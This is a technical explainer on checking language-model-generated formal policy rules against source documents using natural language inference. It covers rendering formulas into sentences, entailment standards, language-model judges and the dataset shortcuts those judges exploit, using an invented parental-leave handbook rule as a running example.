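# Natural language inference as a check on formal policy statements

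## Formal rules, source documents and what entailment means

In natural language inference, a person or a program takes one text, the premise, as given and judges whether a second text, the hypothesis, follows from it, conflicts with it or does neither. Computational linguists set up the task in the 2000s as a general test of language understanding. People now also use it to check formal rules that language models produce from written policies.

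A formal rule is a policy statement in a logic or policy language that a program can apply. Organisations mostly write their policies in prose, in staff handbooks, contracts and compliance manuals, and someone has to translate that prose before software can enforce it. Language models can now do this translation, which is called autoformalisation. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a commercial service that extracts rules from a customer's source document, such as an HR handbook, and later tests a chatbot's answers against them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that converts an organisation's policies into logical rules for reviewing other documents. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use rules in Datalog, a database query language, to block forbidden actions by AI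 agents.

AWS gives this example of a rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The rule is written in SMT-LIB, a standard format for formal logic. SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it operates on, so `(> tenureMonths 12)` means tenureMonths > 12. The variables `isFullTime` and `eligibleForParentalLeave` are each either true or false, and `tenureMonths` is a whole number. The word `and` requires both conditions to hold, and the arrow `=>` means "if … then". In English, the formula means that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, that employee is eligible for parental leave. It is false only if a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is not eligible. Because the arrow runs one way only, the formula does not determine whether part-time staff are eligible, and they might or might not qualify under some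 other rule.

### Why a well-formed rule can still be wrong

Suppose the language model had written 6 in place of 12, or `or` in place of `and`. The formula would still parse and its variables would still have the right types. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic such as whether two formulas are equivalent, would not detect the error unless the formula conflicted with another rule. Neither a compiler nor a solver checks the formula against the handbook. AWS acknowledges that the language models that translate text into logic may make errors, and says that the solver's reasoning is mathematically sound if the translation is correct. A solver that reasons correctly from a wrong rule will still reach wrong conclusions.

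Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested whether rules with the correct form also had the correct meaning. Their system uses a language model to turn sentences from software requirements into access-control rules, and a grammar forces the model's output into a fixed template. All 714 outputs compiled with the grammar, compared with 95.5% without it. The researchers then loaded the rules into enforcement software from the US standards institute NIST and sent it 390 access requests. Every request got the answer they had worked out from the compiled rules, which showed only that the software enforces the rules it is given. Checked against the original sentences, 31 of the 714 outputs were wrong. In 18 of those, a permission or duty had become a bare statement that one thing contains another, and in four a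 condition had disappeared.

That leaves 95.7% of outputs faithful, meaning that the rules match their source, apart from minor problems such as a name that is too general. Only 77.0% had no problem at all. The researchers did not know which system had produced each output, but they did the marking themselves with help from a language model, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The grammar's effect is clearer. It made every output valid but barely changed accuracy, with exact agreement with a human annotator's rules at 44.1% without it and 44.5% with it.

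Better structural tests do not ensure that a rule matches its source sentence. Habib and colleagues give an example in which a sentence lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier, but the well-formed rule extracted from it gives access to the patient's whole record. In earlier work, the group planted errors of this kind in correct rule sets, and five structural tests caught 9.2% of them. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a pipeline for another policy language, Rego, reports that repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different valid policies, and validity gives no reason to prefer one over another. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) criticise the field for scoring formalisations by whether they compile or whether a later task succeeds, since neither directly tests meaning. In their own experiments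 on Texas statutes, a formula must have valid syntax before any comparison of meaning begins, and the model gets up to five attempts to fix the syntax.

A formal rule therefore has to be compared with its source text. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which covers translating policy documents into rules, warns of "plausible but incorrect rules" and calls for rigorous validation. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a translator may omit a clause, add a rule the text does not support, or misstate a condition.

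### Premise, hypothesis and three verdicts

Natural language inference can compare a formal rule with its source document in words. The source document is the premise. The hypothesis is a rendered sentence, which is an ordinary-language version of the rule written by a person or a program. The verdict is "entailed", "contradicted" or "not mentioned" (many datasets call the last one "neutral").

Section 4 of an invented staff handbook reads, "Full-time employees who have worked here for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave." With this section as the premise, the verdict on "A full-time employee with two years' service is eligible for parental leave" is "entailed". If "is eligible" becomes "is not eligible", the verdict is "contradicted". The verdict on "Parental leave lasts 16 weeks" is "not mentioned", since the section gives no length. Separating the two negative verdicts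 helps whoever has to repair the rule. A contradiction suggests that the translator got a condition backwards, whereas "not mentioned" suggests that the translator invented something or that the judge wasn't given the relevant passage.

The task originally had only two labels, true and false, which annotators assigned to pairs of short texts. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describes a shared test that Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran for PASCAL, a European research network, and that drew 17 submissions. Question answering, summarisation and translation all needed programs that could tell when one text's meaning follows from another's, but researchers in each area were working on the problem separately. For instance, a program asked what Peugeot makes should recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated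 car factory supplies the answer.

Two years later, *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) described a NIST pilot that split the negative answer into "no" and "unknown". The main task still used two labels, but even so the organisers dropped 19.2% of the pairs because annotators disagreed, usually where the hypothesis was more specific than the text. A formal rule is often more specific than its source too.

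These early datasets were too small for training neural networks. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Workers read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The team gathered labels from five people for about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of those pairs and all five agreed on 58%. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label, which is for sentences that might be true. The team also found that a contradiction can depend on what the sentences refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Similarly, two handbook clauses with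 different notice periods conflict only if they cover the same staff.

The SNLI dataset is built from photo captions, which contain hardly any obligations. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) noted that words such as "should", along with reasoning about time and belief, were so rare in SNLI that they hardly affected a program's score. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten kinds of writing and speech, including government reports and telephone calls. MultiNLI is closer to policy language, but its premises average 22 words, while a handbook may run to a hundred pages.

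### What counts as following from a text

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true. The challenge organisers wanted a looser definition, closer to ordinary reading. In the 2007 version, a text entails a hypothesis if a person with common background knowledge can infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", and annotators had to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain.

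The two standards can disagree about a policy. Many readers would infer from section 4 that part-time employees do not get parental leave, because an employer who meant to include them would probably not have written "full-time". That conclusion does not follow by strict logic. A judge applying the relaxed standard might accept a rule that denies leave to part-time staff, although the employer never wrote such a rule.

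In *Defining Textual Entailment*, a philosophical review from 2018, Korman, Mack and colleagues think that "most likely true" is too loose a standard. Someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets can infer that he very probably lost, but the text does not establish who won. They propose instead that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis from the text. Entailment then depends on the readership, since a chemist can draw conclusions from a chemical name that other people cannot. This definition suits policies better, because a rule can hold for nearly all staff without being in the handbook.

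Strict logic handles real documents badly, even when the rules being checked are formal. A contradictory text strictly entails everything, so a handbook with one inconsistency would support any rule at all. Strict logic also mishandles exceptions. Suppose section 19 of the invented handbook reads, "Staff on fixed-term contracts are not eligible for parental leave." Section 4 alone supports the parental-leave rule, but the whole handbook does not, because a full-time employee 18 months into a fixed-term contract meets both of the rule's conditions and gets no leave. A judge who has both sections should answer "contradicted". In strict logic, however, an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, so section 4, taken literally, still entails the rule even though section 19 contradicts it.

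Human readers take section 19 as a limit on section 4. Korman and colleagues defend the general point that adding text can remove an entailment, though their examples turn on irony, as when a children's story declares a tree happy and then adds "But not really." They also hold that when a witness makes two flatly incompatible statements, the testimony still entails each of them. The verdict on the handbook thus depends on reading section 19 as an exception and not as a second, conflicting claim. Anyone used to policy documents will read it that way. The repaired rule needs a new variable:

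`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) (not isFixedTerm)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Under either standard, whether one statement entails another is a separate question from whether either is true. "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", even though both are false.

### The check in four steps

The whole procedure, the entailment check, runs as follows.

1. Take one formal rule.
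2. Write it as an ordinary sentence, with a fixed template or a language model.
3. Select the source text that will serve as the premise.
4. Obtain a verdict from a judge, which may be a language model or a smaller classifier.

Habib and colleagues built a version of this. A template turns each access rule into a plain English sentence, and a language model, in a separate call, compares that sentence with the policy sentence the rule came from. The model also gets the two preceding sentences, but only to work out what words like "he" refer to. It reports whether the source states the rule for the same resource or for a broader, narrower or different one, and gives a one-line reason. A person reviews every mismatch before the rule takes effect.

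For the parental-leave rule, a premise that narrow would contain section 4 and nothing from section 19. The judge would answer "entailed", which would be correct for the text it was given. Step 3 can therefore determine the outcome before the judge runs. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work on statutes, where one section may define a term used in another or suspend a duty that appears elsewhere, but their system formalises each rule in isolation.

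### Four questions to keep apart

An "entailed" verdict answers one question: does the document support the sentence? People who use the check usually care about three more.

One question is whether the English sentence matches the formal rule. AWS recommends defining `tenureMonths` as the number of complete months of employment. An employee with 12 months and three weeks of service then counts as 12, so a rule that requires `tenureMonths > 12` does not grant the leave. The English phrase "more than 12 months" includes that employee. A judge who sees only the English will approve the sentence, leaving the discrepancy in the formula.

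Coverage is the share of the document's requirements that appear in the rules. A single faithful rule can pass the check even if the rest of the handbook is untranslated, so Palumbo and colleagues test coverage and faithfulness separately, and AWS reports a coverage score beside an accuracy score. Improving coverage can also create conflicts between rules. If someone notices that section 19 has no rule and adds `(=> isFixedTerm (not eligibleForParentalLeave))`, the new rule conflicts with the original one for every full-time, fixed-term employee with more than 12 complete months of service. A solver can find that conflict, but someone has to consult the handbook to decide which rule should give way.

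Last, the document may be wrong. The handbook may be out of date, or the law may entitle fixed-term staff to the leave that section 19 denies them. The check assumes its premise is true, so a rule that reproduces the mistake will pass.

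## Turning a formal rule into a sentence

The judge in an entailment check reads a sentence written from the formal rule, not the rule itself. If the two differ in meaning, a wrong rule can pass even though the judge makes no mistake. The sentence can come from a fixed template, a program that builds it from a logical form, or a language model.

### Templates, generation rules and language models

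A template has one English pattern for each operator. In SMT-LIB, `(=> A B)` becomes "If A, then B", `(not A)` becomes "it is not the case that A", and `(> x 12)` becomes "x is greater than 12". A person also writes a phrase for each variable, such as "the employee works full-time" for `isFullTime`. AWS lists a handful of operators for its rules, so a full set of patterns fits on a page. Habib and colleagues built an access-control system that works this way.

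A template always turns the same formula into the same sentence. If the translator wrote 6 instead of 12, the sentence contains a 6, and if the translator reversed the arrow, the sentence reverses the implication too. The template contains no information about what leave policies normally look like, so it cannot make a strange rule read like a normal one.

Templates fail when two different formulas produce the same English. If a template simply prints "and" and "or" between the parts, both of these conditions become "the employee is a manager or works full-time and has more than 12 months' service":

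`(or isManager (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))`

`(and (or isManager isFullTime) (> tenureMonths 12))`

A manager in their first week meets the first condition but not the second. The template needs extra words ("either … or both … and …") or an indented list to distinguish the two. With deeper nesting, the sentences stay accurate but become very hard to read.

Rule-based generation needs a logical form that marks who did what to whom. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, represent each sentence as an event with participants. In their notation, "A manager signed the form" becomes:

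∃x y e. Manager(x) ∧ Form(y) ∧ Signed(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)

Here ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and e is the act of signing. To turn the formula into English, a program first divides it into smaller formulas if it contains an implication. It then splits the formula at each "and" and separates the roles (agent, patient, location) from the descriptions (father, blonde, small). It combines the descriptions of each thing into a noun phrase, then puts the agent before the verb and the patient after it.

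The program writes only what it finds in the formula. "The boy is inside of the building" comes back as "Boy in side building". When the formula lacks the role that links the building to the event, the program prints "Boy in side", and a reader notices the gap at once. Quan and colleagues measure faithfulness with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two sentences and is close to 1 when they are alike. This score is less sensitive to the gap. The complete version scored 0.93, and the version without the building still scored 0.81, which is above the average of 0.79 that their system reached on its best-scoring dataset. A sentence can therefore score high with content missing. An entailment judge is better than a similarity score for checking these sentences.

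The broken English also loses information. "Boy in side building" could describe one boy or every boy, and the formulas themselves often contain mistakes of this kind. When Quan and colleagues checked samples of 100 formalisations by hand, they found that an earlier system running on the model DeepSeek-V3 had confused "some" and "all", or made a similar error, in 10% to 31% of them, depending on the dataset. A theorem prover does not detect such errors. The method also suits policies poorly, because the parental-leave formula has no events or roles, only two true-or-false variables and a number.

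A language model can turn almost any formula into fluent English without prepared patterns, but the sentence may not match the formula. Amrollahi and colleagues gave their model the formula and a list of the defined predicates (named properties and relations). Its sentences tended to repeat the predicate names word for word and were longer than the original statutes. A small entailment classifier then often labelled them as stricter than the source, even when the formalisation was faithful. The model also turned some exceptions into positive statements.

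Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, asked a language model to describe formal conditions on Java code. In their worked example, the descriptions revealed one error but missed two others. The requirement is that after a program inserts an item at a valid position in a list, the item at that position is the inserted one. One candidate formula wrongly left out the position at the very end of the list. The model's description preserved the mistake, and a judge that compared it with the requirement clause by clause scored it 0.525, where 1 is a perfect match. Another candidate compared the two items in a way that fails when the inserted item is null, Java's empty value. Its description used the word "equals", which fits both safe and unsafe comparisons, and scored 1. The description of a candidate that would not compile because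 of a stray bracket also scored 1.

### What the sentence must make explicit

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of logical translation, lists the usual errors: a reversed conditional, the wrong connective, a missing or added "not", and "some" confused with "all". It takes most of this list from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students. A sentence written from a formal rule can expose an error only if its wording is unambiguous on that point. Ordinary English is often ambiguous, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues found in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) when they re-examined two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas. For a policy rule, the sentence has to make six things clear.

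- Which way the conditional runs. One MALLS sentence reads, "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The dataset's formula had it backwards, so that every relaxing vacation includes both.
- Whether the condition is enough, required, or both. "An organisation is non-profit if it has a charitable mission" might give one way to qualify or might define the term. "If" should introduce a condition that is enough and "only if" one that is required.
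- How far "and", "or" and "not" reach. "Not on a fixed-term contract and full-time" might deny one thing or the combination. "Either … or" is also unclear about whether both can hold.
- Whether the rule covers everyone or someone. "An employee must hold a first-aid certificate" could apply to each employee, or one certificate-holder per office could satisfy it.
- Whether the rule permits, requires or forbids. "Staff may not work on Sundays" could be a ban or a prediction. SMT-LIB has no built-in operator for "must" or "may", so the distinction has to come from the variables and their definitions.
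- The exact threshold and its unit. Liu and colleagues point out that people use "positive" both for numbers above zero and for numbers that are zero or more. AWS's documentation has a variable for interest rates in which 0.05 means 5%. Under that definition, a rule with `(> interestRate 5)` applies only above 500%, although "the interest rate is greater than 5" looks perfectly sensible.

The parental-leave rule from the previous section shows how much depends on wording:

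`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Since `tenureMonths` counts only complete months, "more than 12" means at least 13. A good rendering is "If an employee works full-time and has completed at least 13 months of continuous employment, then that employee is eligible for parental leave." A judge will still answer "entailed", because everyone with 13 complete months has more than 12. But a person comparing the sentence with the handbook can see that the rule is narrower than the handbook's.

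Each of these versions sounds natural and allows a reading that the formula does not support:

| Bad rendering | Reading it allows |
|---|---|
| Full-time employees are eligible for parental leave after 12 months. | Someone with exactly 12 months' service qualifies. |
| Employees are eligible for parental leave only if they work full-time and have completed at least 13 months. | Part-time staff never qualify, and meeting both conditions may not be enough. |
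| Parental leave is for full-time employees who have completed at least 13 months. | Nobody else qualifies. |
| Employees with at least 13 months of full-time work are eligible for parental leave. | Someone who now works part-time qualifies because of earlier full-time work. |
| Full-time employees may take parental leave once they have completed 13 months. | Eligible staff can start their leave without anyone's approval. |

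A bad rendering can cause a false rejection, in which the check flags a correct rule. Section 4 of the handbook does not exclude part-time staff, so a careful judge would answer "not mentioned" to the "only if" version. A bad rendering can also cause a false acceptance, in which the check passes an incorrect rule. "Parental leave is for full-time employees who have completed at least 13 months" is a passable description of the correct formula, but it describes the reversed formula just as well, so a judge who accepts the sentence has not ruled out the reversed rule.

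### How a sentence can hide a wrong rule

The reversed formula is:

`(=> eligibleForParentalLeave (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))`

The reversed rule means that anyone who is eligible works full-time and has at least 13 complete months of service, but it doesn't make anyone eligible. A language model that has seen many leave policies in training may nevertheless write "Full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave", because policies normally look like that. This silently corrects the rule in English but leaves the formula unchanged. The judge then compares the sentence with section 4 and correctly answers "entailed", so the reversed rule passes.

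The best evidence that models tend to correct faulty formulas when describing them comes from the opposite task, turning English into formulas. Liu and colleagues altered correct specifications to make 66 incorrect or misleading ones, described them in English, and asked models to formalise the descriptions as written. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, got 28.8% of them right in at least one of five attempts, compared with 81.3% of the 416 ordinary specifications in the main dataset. GPT-oss, a larger model, got 69.7% and 91.8% respectively. The researchers suggest that models are biased towards assertions that look valid. Their experiment doesn't measure how often models correct formulas when describing them, but the same bias would have that effect, and it would be most harmful for the faulty rules that the check is meant to catch.

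Predicate and variable names can hide errors even in a sentence generated from a template. A solver would give the same answers if someone replaced `eligibleForParentalLeave` with `p7` everywhere. But to a person or a language model, the name suggests a workplace entitlement, perhaps a paid one, and the formula defines none of this. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 3,091 groups of reasoning problems whose logic stayed the same while their form changed. The models' answers were particularly sensitive to changes in the symbols and in the conclusion.

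The danger is greatest when a name contains part of the rule. Take this formula:

`(=> isFullTime eligibleAfter12Months)`

A template would print "If an employee works full-time, then the employee is eligible after 12 months", and a judge might well mark it as supported by section 4. But the formula contains no comparison with `tenureMonths`. Software applying it would set `eligibleAfter12Months` to true for a full-time employee on their first day, and the program that grants leave might then grant it. Brunello and colleagues often found similar names in MALLS, such as `WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents`, and split them into their parts. Amrollahi and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting each predicate to one concept and keeping numeric thresholds out of the names.

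### Judging the formula directly

Writing the formula as an English sentence can introduce errors, and the check may not need this step. Language models can read formulas, so a judge could compare the formula directly with the source text.

Brunello and colleagues tested this on FOLIO, a collection of short stories and conclusions with matching formulas, and MALLS, whose sentences and formulas came from GPT-4. They first corrected the datasets by hand. Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half of the 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries, then checked each other's half. The reviewers disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO cases and 7% of MALLS cases, and settled these by discussion. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. Some FOLIO entries are whole stories of about six sentences, and a single mistake makes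 the entire entry wrong. Of the 117 wrong FOLIO entries, 29 had syntax errors that a parser could catch, but most of the errors were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning.

The researchers then gave three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-4o-mini, the English text, the formula and a definition of every symbol. Each model had to answer "yes" if the formula was correct, "no" if it was wrong, or "?" if the English was ambiguous or the model was unsure. If it answered "no" or "?", it also had to propose a better formula. The team tried 16 prompts, which combined four methods with four styles of instruction. The methods were step-by-step reasoning, worked examples, both together, and a checklist of four properties. The styles ranged from neutral to adversarial. The adversarial prompts told the model to assume the formula was wrong until it had searched for flaws and found none.

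Gemma was the best judge. It marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. With the better prompts, it accepted about half the entries in each dataset, and more than 97% of those were correct. The other models were less reliable. Across all models, prompts and datasets, 93.3% of accepted formulas were correct, but this includes a control set of 213 student exercises with essentially no errors to miss. Without the control set, the figure is about 90%. The checklist and the two more sceptical styles gave Gemma significantly worse results than the simpler prompts, so telling a judge to be suspicious does not reliably improve it.

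A human reviewer can also use these verdicts to decide which entries to check first. The researchers estimate that a reviewer who started with the "?" and "no" cases would bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy after checking about 20% of it, and MALLS after about 5%. Reviewing the original entries in random order would require checking about 76% of either dataset. The savings would probably be smaller with real reviewers, because the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. Part of the gain comes from the formulas the model proposed rather than from its verdicts.

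Policies are harder to check. Brunello and colleagues gave the judge human-checked definitions and the exact text behind each formula, whereas an organisation may have to find the relevant clauses in a long handbook. Their basic prompt also told the judge to accept a formula that was the best approximation possible with the available symbols, which would be risky for a policy. If the vocabulary has no variable for fixed-term contracts, a judge following that instruction could accept the parental-leave rule without its exception.

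Direct judgement removes one source of error, because the judge sees the arrow, the brackets and the number 12 as they are, without a writer's improvements. But the judge still reads the name `eligibleForParentalLeave` and may interpret the rule charitably for the same reasons a writer would. Brunello and colleagues did not test rendered sentences on the same formulas, so their results don't show which method catches more errors.

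The strongest argument for turning a rule into a sentence is that people who don't know formal logic can read it. A personnel manager who knows the leave policy well may not notice a reversed arrow in SMT-LIB but will probably object to "Anyone who is eligible for parental leave works full-time." AWS designs its accuracy report for such subject experts. The report links each rule to numbered statements from the source document and explains in words how they support it. Classifiers trained on datasets such as SNLI and MultiNLI also need an English sentence, because those datasets contain no formulas. A written sentence also leaves a record, so when a bad rule gets through, someone can see whether the writer or the judge made the mistake.

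Using both routes makes sense for most organisations. A template produces the sentence that people read, a language model evaluates the formula directly as a second check, and a person reviews any rule on which the two verdicts differ. This adds one model call per rule.

### Practical choices

Each sentence should make one claim, so that the judge's verdict applies only to that claim. A rule can be split if the resulting sentences are together logically equivalent to it. `(=> A (and B C))` splits into "If A, then B" and "If A, then C". `(=> (or A B) C)` splits into "If A, then C" and "If B, then C", which also removes an ambiguous "or". The parental-leave rule cannot be split this way because its "and" is in the condition. "If an employee works full-time, then that employee is eligible" would be a much more generous rule.

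The writer and the judge both need the variable definitions. AWS contrasts a vague description of `tenureMonths`, "How long the employee has worked", with a detailed one that gives the unit and includes an instruction for the translator to convert years into months. A writer with only the vague description must guess the unit. Brunello and colleagues store two phrases for each predicate, such as "is a student" for when it holds and "is not a student" for when it does not. A template can insert these phrases directly, which avoids much of the clumsy English.

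The writer should not see the source text. With the handbook open, the writer could copy its wording, and the judge in the entailment check would then be comparing the handbook with itself. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) does show the original to the writer, which works well for its purpose of altering the logic of reasoning puzzles while keeping the new sentences close to the old ones. It gives a language model the changed formula along with the original sentence, "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book", and asks it to correct the sentence, so that "right" becomes "left".

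Variable definitions can also reveal the source text. If someone defines `eligibleForParentalLeave` as "true for full-time employees with more than 12 months' service", the writer can reproduce the policy without looking at the formula's conditions. The definition should explain what eligibility is and leave out who has it. The writing step should also be a separate model call with no memory of the translation, as in Amrollahi and colleagues' system.

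An organisation can test whether its writer silently corrects faulty rules before relying on it. Someone takes a few correct rules, reverses the arrow in one about parental leave, changes 12 to 6 in another and swaps "and" for "or" in a third, then has the writer describe them. If the writer describes the reversed rule as an ordinary leave policy, it is not safe to use in the check.

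## How a language model judges whether a text supports a sentence

Finding the right clause in a long handbook is a separate problem from judging whether that clause supports a sentence. A language model can still misjudge support when the premise is only the right clause, and the clause is short.

### Classifiers and prompted models

One kind of judge is a classifier, a fairly small neural network trained on inference datasets such as MultiNLI. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for instance 0.91 for "entailed", 0.07 for "not mentioned" and 0.02 for "contradicted". The other kind is a general language model, which receives written instructions (a prompt) and writes a verdict, usually with a reason. A classifier gives no reasons, but it needs less computing power, and an organisation can set a threshold on its probabilities, so that a sentence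 with 0.95 for "entailed" passes and a person checks one with 0.60.

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared a classifier with three small language models on 2,035 scientific and medical claims. Each model decided whether five sentences from a source supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best language model, Qwen3 8B, had a macro-F1 score of 0.79, and the classifier had 0.32. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three labels, and a perfect score is 1.

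This comparison is hard on the classifier. It saw one sentence at a time, and the researchers combined its five answers with a formula that left out the neutral probability:

P(support) = S / (S + C)

S and C are the entailment and contradiction probabilities, each weighted by relevance and summed over the five sentences. The verdict was "support" if S/(S + C) was at least 0.52, "contradict" if it was 0.48 or lower, and "not enough evidence" only in the narrow range between. Since "not enough evidence" was the right answer for half the claims, the classifier was unlikely to do well.

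*InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and classifiers on claims with either all the supporting evidence or only part of it. On school-science claims, GPT-4o accepted 97% of those with complete evidence and about two-thirds of those with a piece missing. One classifier accepted 87% and 21%, but on claims that required several steps of reasoning, it accepted fewer than half of those with complete evidence. The language models dated from 2024, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was nearly as cautious as the classifiers. Still, the pattern matters for policies, where the missing piece is often a condition. A language model is more likely than a classifier to accept a rule that the clause only partly supports, but less likely to flag a correct one.

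### The parts of a prompt

This prompt would suit the parental-leave rule:

```
PREMISE (staff handbook, section 4)
Full-time employees who have worked here for more than
12 months are eligible for parental leave.

SENTENCE
If an employee works full-time and has completed at least
13 months of continuous employment, then that employee is
eligible for parental leave.

Use only the premise. Ignore employment law and what other
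employers do. Judge the sentence exactly as written.

The model compares the sentence with a text, called the premise, and chooses one of three labels. It labels the sentence "entailed" if a careful reader who accepts the premise would be justified in accepting the whole sentence, and "contradicted" if the premise contains a statement that conflicts with the sentence. It uses "not mentioned" for all other cases, including when the premise doesn't address the subject.

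ANSWER IN THIS ORDER
1. Quote: copy the deciding words from the premise, or "none".
2. Reason: compare who is covered, each condition and each number.
3. Label.
```

The words "exactly as written" discourage a charitable reading. A medical prompt in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a similar instruction not to "weaken, strengthen, or reinterpret the claim". The prompt also separates confidence in the assessment from confidence that the claim is true, which a judge could otherwise confuse.

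The label definitions matter most for "not mentioned". *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes a large fact-checking exercise, warns that a judge without an explicit rule treats a statement as refuted when the text doesn't mention it. Its prompt states the rule and gives three worked examples. Even with good definitions, judges tend to be least reliable on this label. The judge in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 0.95 for agreement and 0.93 for disagreement against human labels, but 0.80 for neutral.

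The quotation comes first because a program can check it. If the quoted words do not occur in the premise, the judge has made them up, and the rest of its answer can be skipped. The reason comes before the label because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a reason that follows the label can't have influenced it. Putting the reason first may improve accuracy only modestly. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Up to 5.5% of the time, a judge opened with one choice but settled on the other after reasoning. Yet taking the first word as the verdict changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions.

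A judge's accuracy also depends on what the prompt asks. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings were close to useless for telling good explanations from bad. But when asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, one of the models scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a policy, it is therefore better to ask the judge to compare each condition and number with the text than to ask "Is this rule correct?" However, Cheng and colleagues found that elaborate prompts did not consistently beat a plain one.

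The prompt should omit irrelevant information, such as who wrote the rule or whether a solver has approved it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges both confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but one rejected the transfer after receiving a false note that an expert had found the work faulty. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of such irrelevant cues. The median language-model judge of 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, slightly more than the older GPT-4o.

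### Guessing from the sentence alone

A judge can sometimes get the right label without using the premise. In 2018 two groups, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, trained programs that were given only the hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI, and both groups' programs scored well above chance. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, especially words such as "not", "no" and "never", which were disproportionately common in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the experiment with a simple program that uses only words and word pairs. It labelled 54% of the MultiNLI hypotheses correctly, compared with about a third for guessing.

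The two researchers then tested whether eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, use the same clues. They needed sentence pairs that no model had seen in training, so they took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its clues. The researchers deleted every noun, which leaves a person with little to go on, and measured how much of each model's performance survived:

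R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score on intact text − chance)

R is 100 if the deletion does no harm and 0 if it reduces the model to guessing. Every model had a higher R on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75) than on the pairs without clues (37 to 57). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way had a higher R on the pairs without clues.

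Current models evidently pick up these clues but don't depend on them. They were right on 93% to 98% of intact pairs without clues. The exact gaps are uncertain because most pairs had a single human annotator and the two styles also differed in length.

Section 19 of the invented handbook denies parental leave to staff on fixed-term contracts. Suppose the rendered sentence is "If an employee is on a fixed-term contract, then that employee is not eligible for parental leave." The correct verdict is "entailed". A judge that associates "not" with contradiction would answer "contradicted" and flag a correct rule. Policies contain many prohibitions, so this error could be common.

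Sentences written by language models contain clues of their own. The first study in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on sentences from other models than on human-written ones. An organisation that trains its own judge on model-written examples may end up with one that judges writing habits instead of whether the text supports the sentence.

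### Word overlap

Another shortcut is to answer "entailed" whenever the sentence reuses the premise's words. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS to expose this shortcut. Its hypotheses rearrange words from the premise, copy an unbroken stretch of it, or copy a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) quotes a typical pair, with the premise "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and the hypothesis "The scientist advised the judge." The premise does not support the hypothesis, even though it contains all of the hypothesis's words.

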